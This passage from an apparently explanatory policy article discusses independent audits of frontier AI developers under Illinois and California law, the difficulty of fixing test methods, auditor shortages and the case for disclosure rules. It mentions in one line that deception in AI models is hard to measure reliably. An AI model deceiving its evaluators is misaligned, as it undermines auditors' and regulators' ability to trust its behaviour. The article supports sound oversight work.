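None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its requirement to publish. The Illinois act also lets a developer follow a federal law instead if the state agency finds the federal requirements, including those on independent audits, at least substantially equivalent. The agency might decide that a federal audit with a secret report does not meet that standard.

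### Objections to fixing audit rules now

The Carnegie study describes the main difficulty as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study favours laws like SB 53 partly because disclosure produces the evidence later rules will need.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a review of American bills, executive actions and industry plans, gives more specific grounds for caution. Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A legislature that wrote particular tests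 into law could end up requiring companies to pass bad ones.

Illinois has partly avoided this by leaving the methods to auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But frontier AI has no such settled standards, so two honest auditors could examine the same company in very different ways, as happened with the first audits of online platforms. In California, working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help develop criteria, which the state will review regularly. This should keep the criteria more current than a statute, though it also gives the companies a say in how the state will judge their auditors.

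There may also be too few auditors. California's legislators thought in 2025 that auditors would need until 2030 to prepare, and Illinois has given them until 2028. If only a few firms are ready by 2028, developers may have to choose between large consultancies with little experience of frontier models and small specialists with close ties to the AI industry.

These are good reasons to be careful about prescribing tests, but much weaker reasons to delay disclosure rules. Nobody needs a reliable measure of deception in AI models to state who paid the auditor, how long the audit took or what the company removed from the report. Such rules would cost little to follow and would still make sense after the tests change.

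Illinois sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first published report may not appear until well into 2028. Legislators in Virginia and in Congress may have to vote on their own bills before they can read it.
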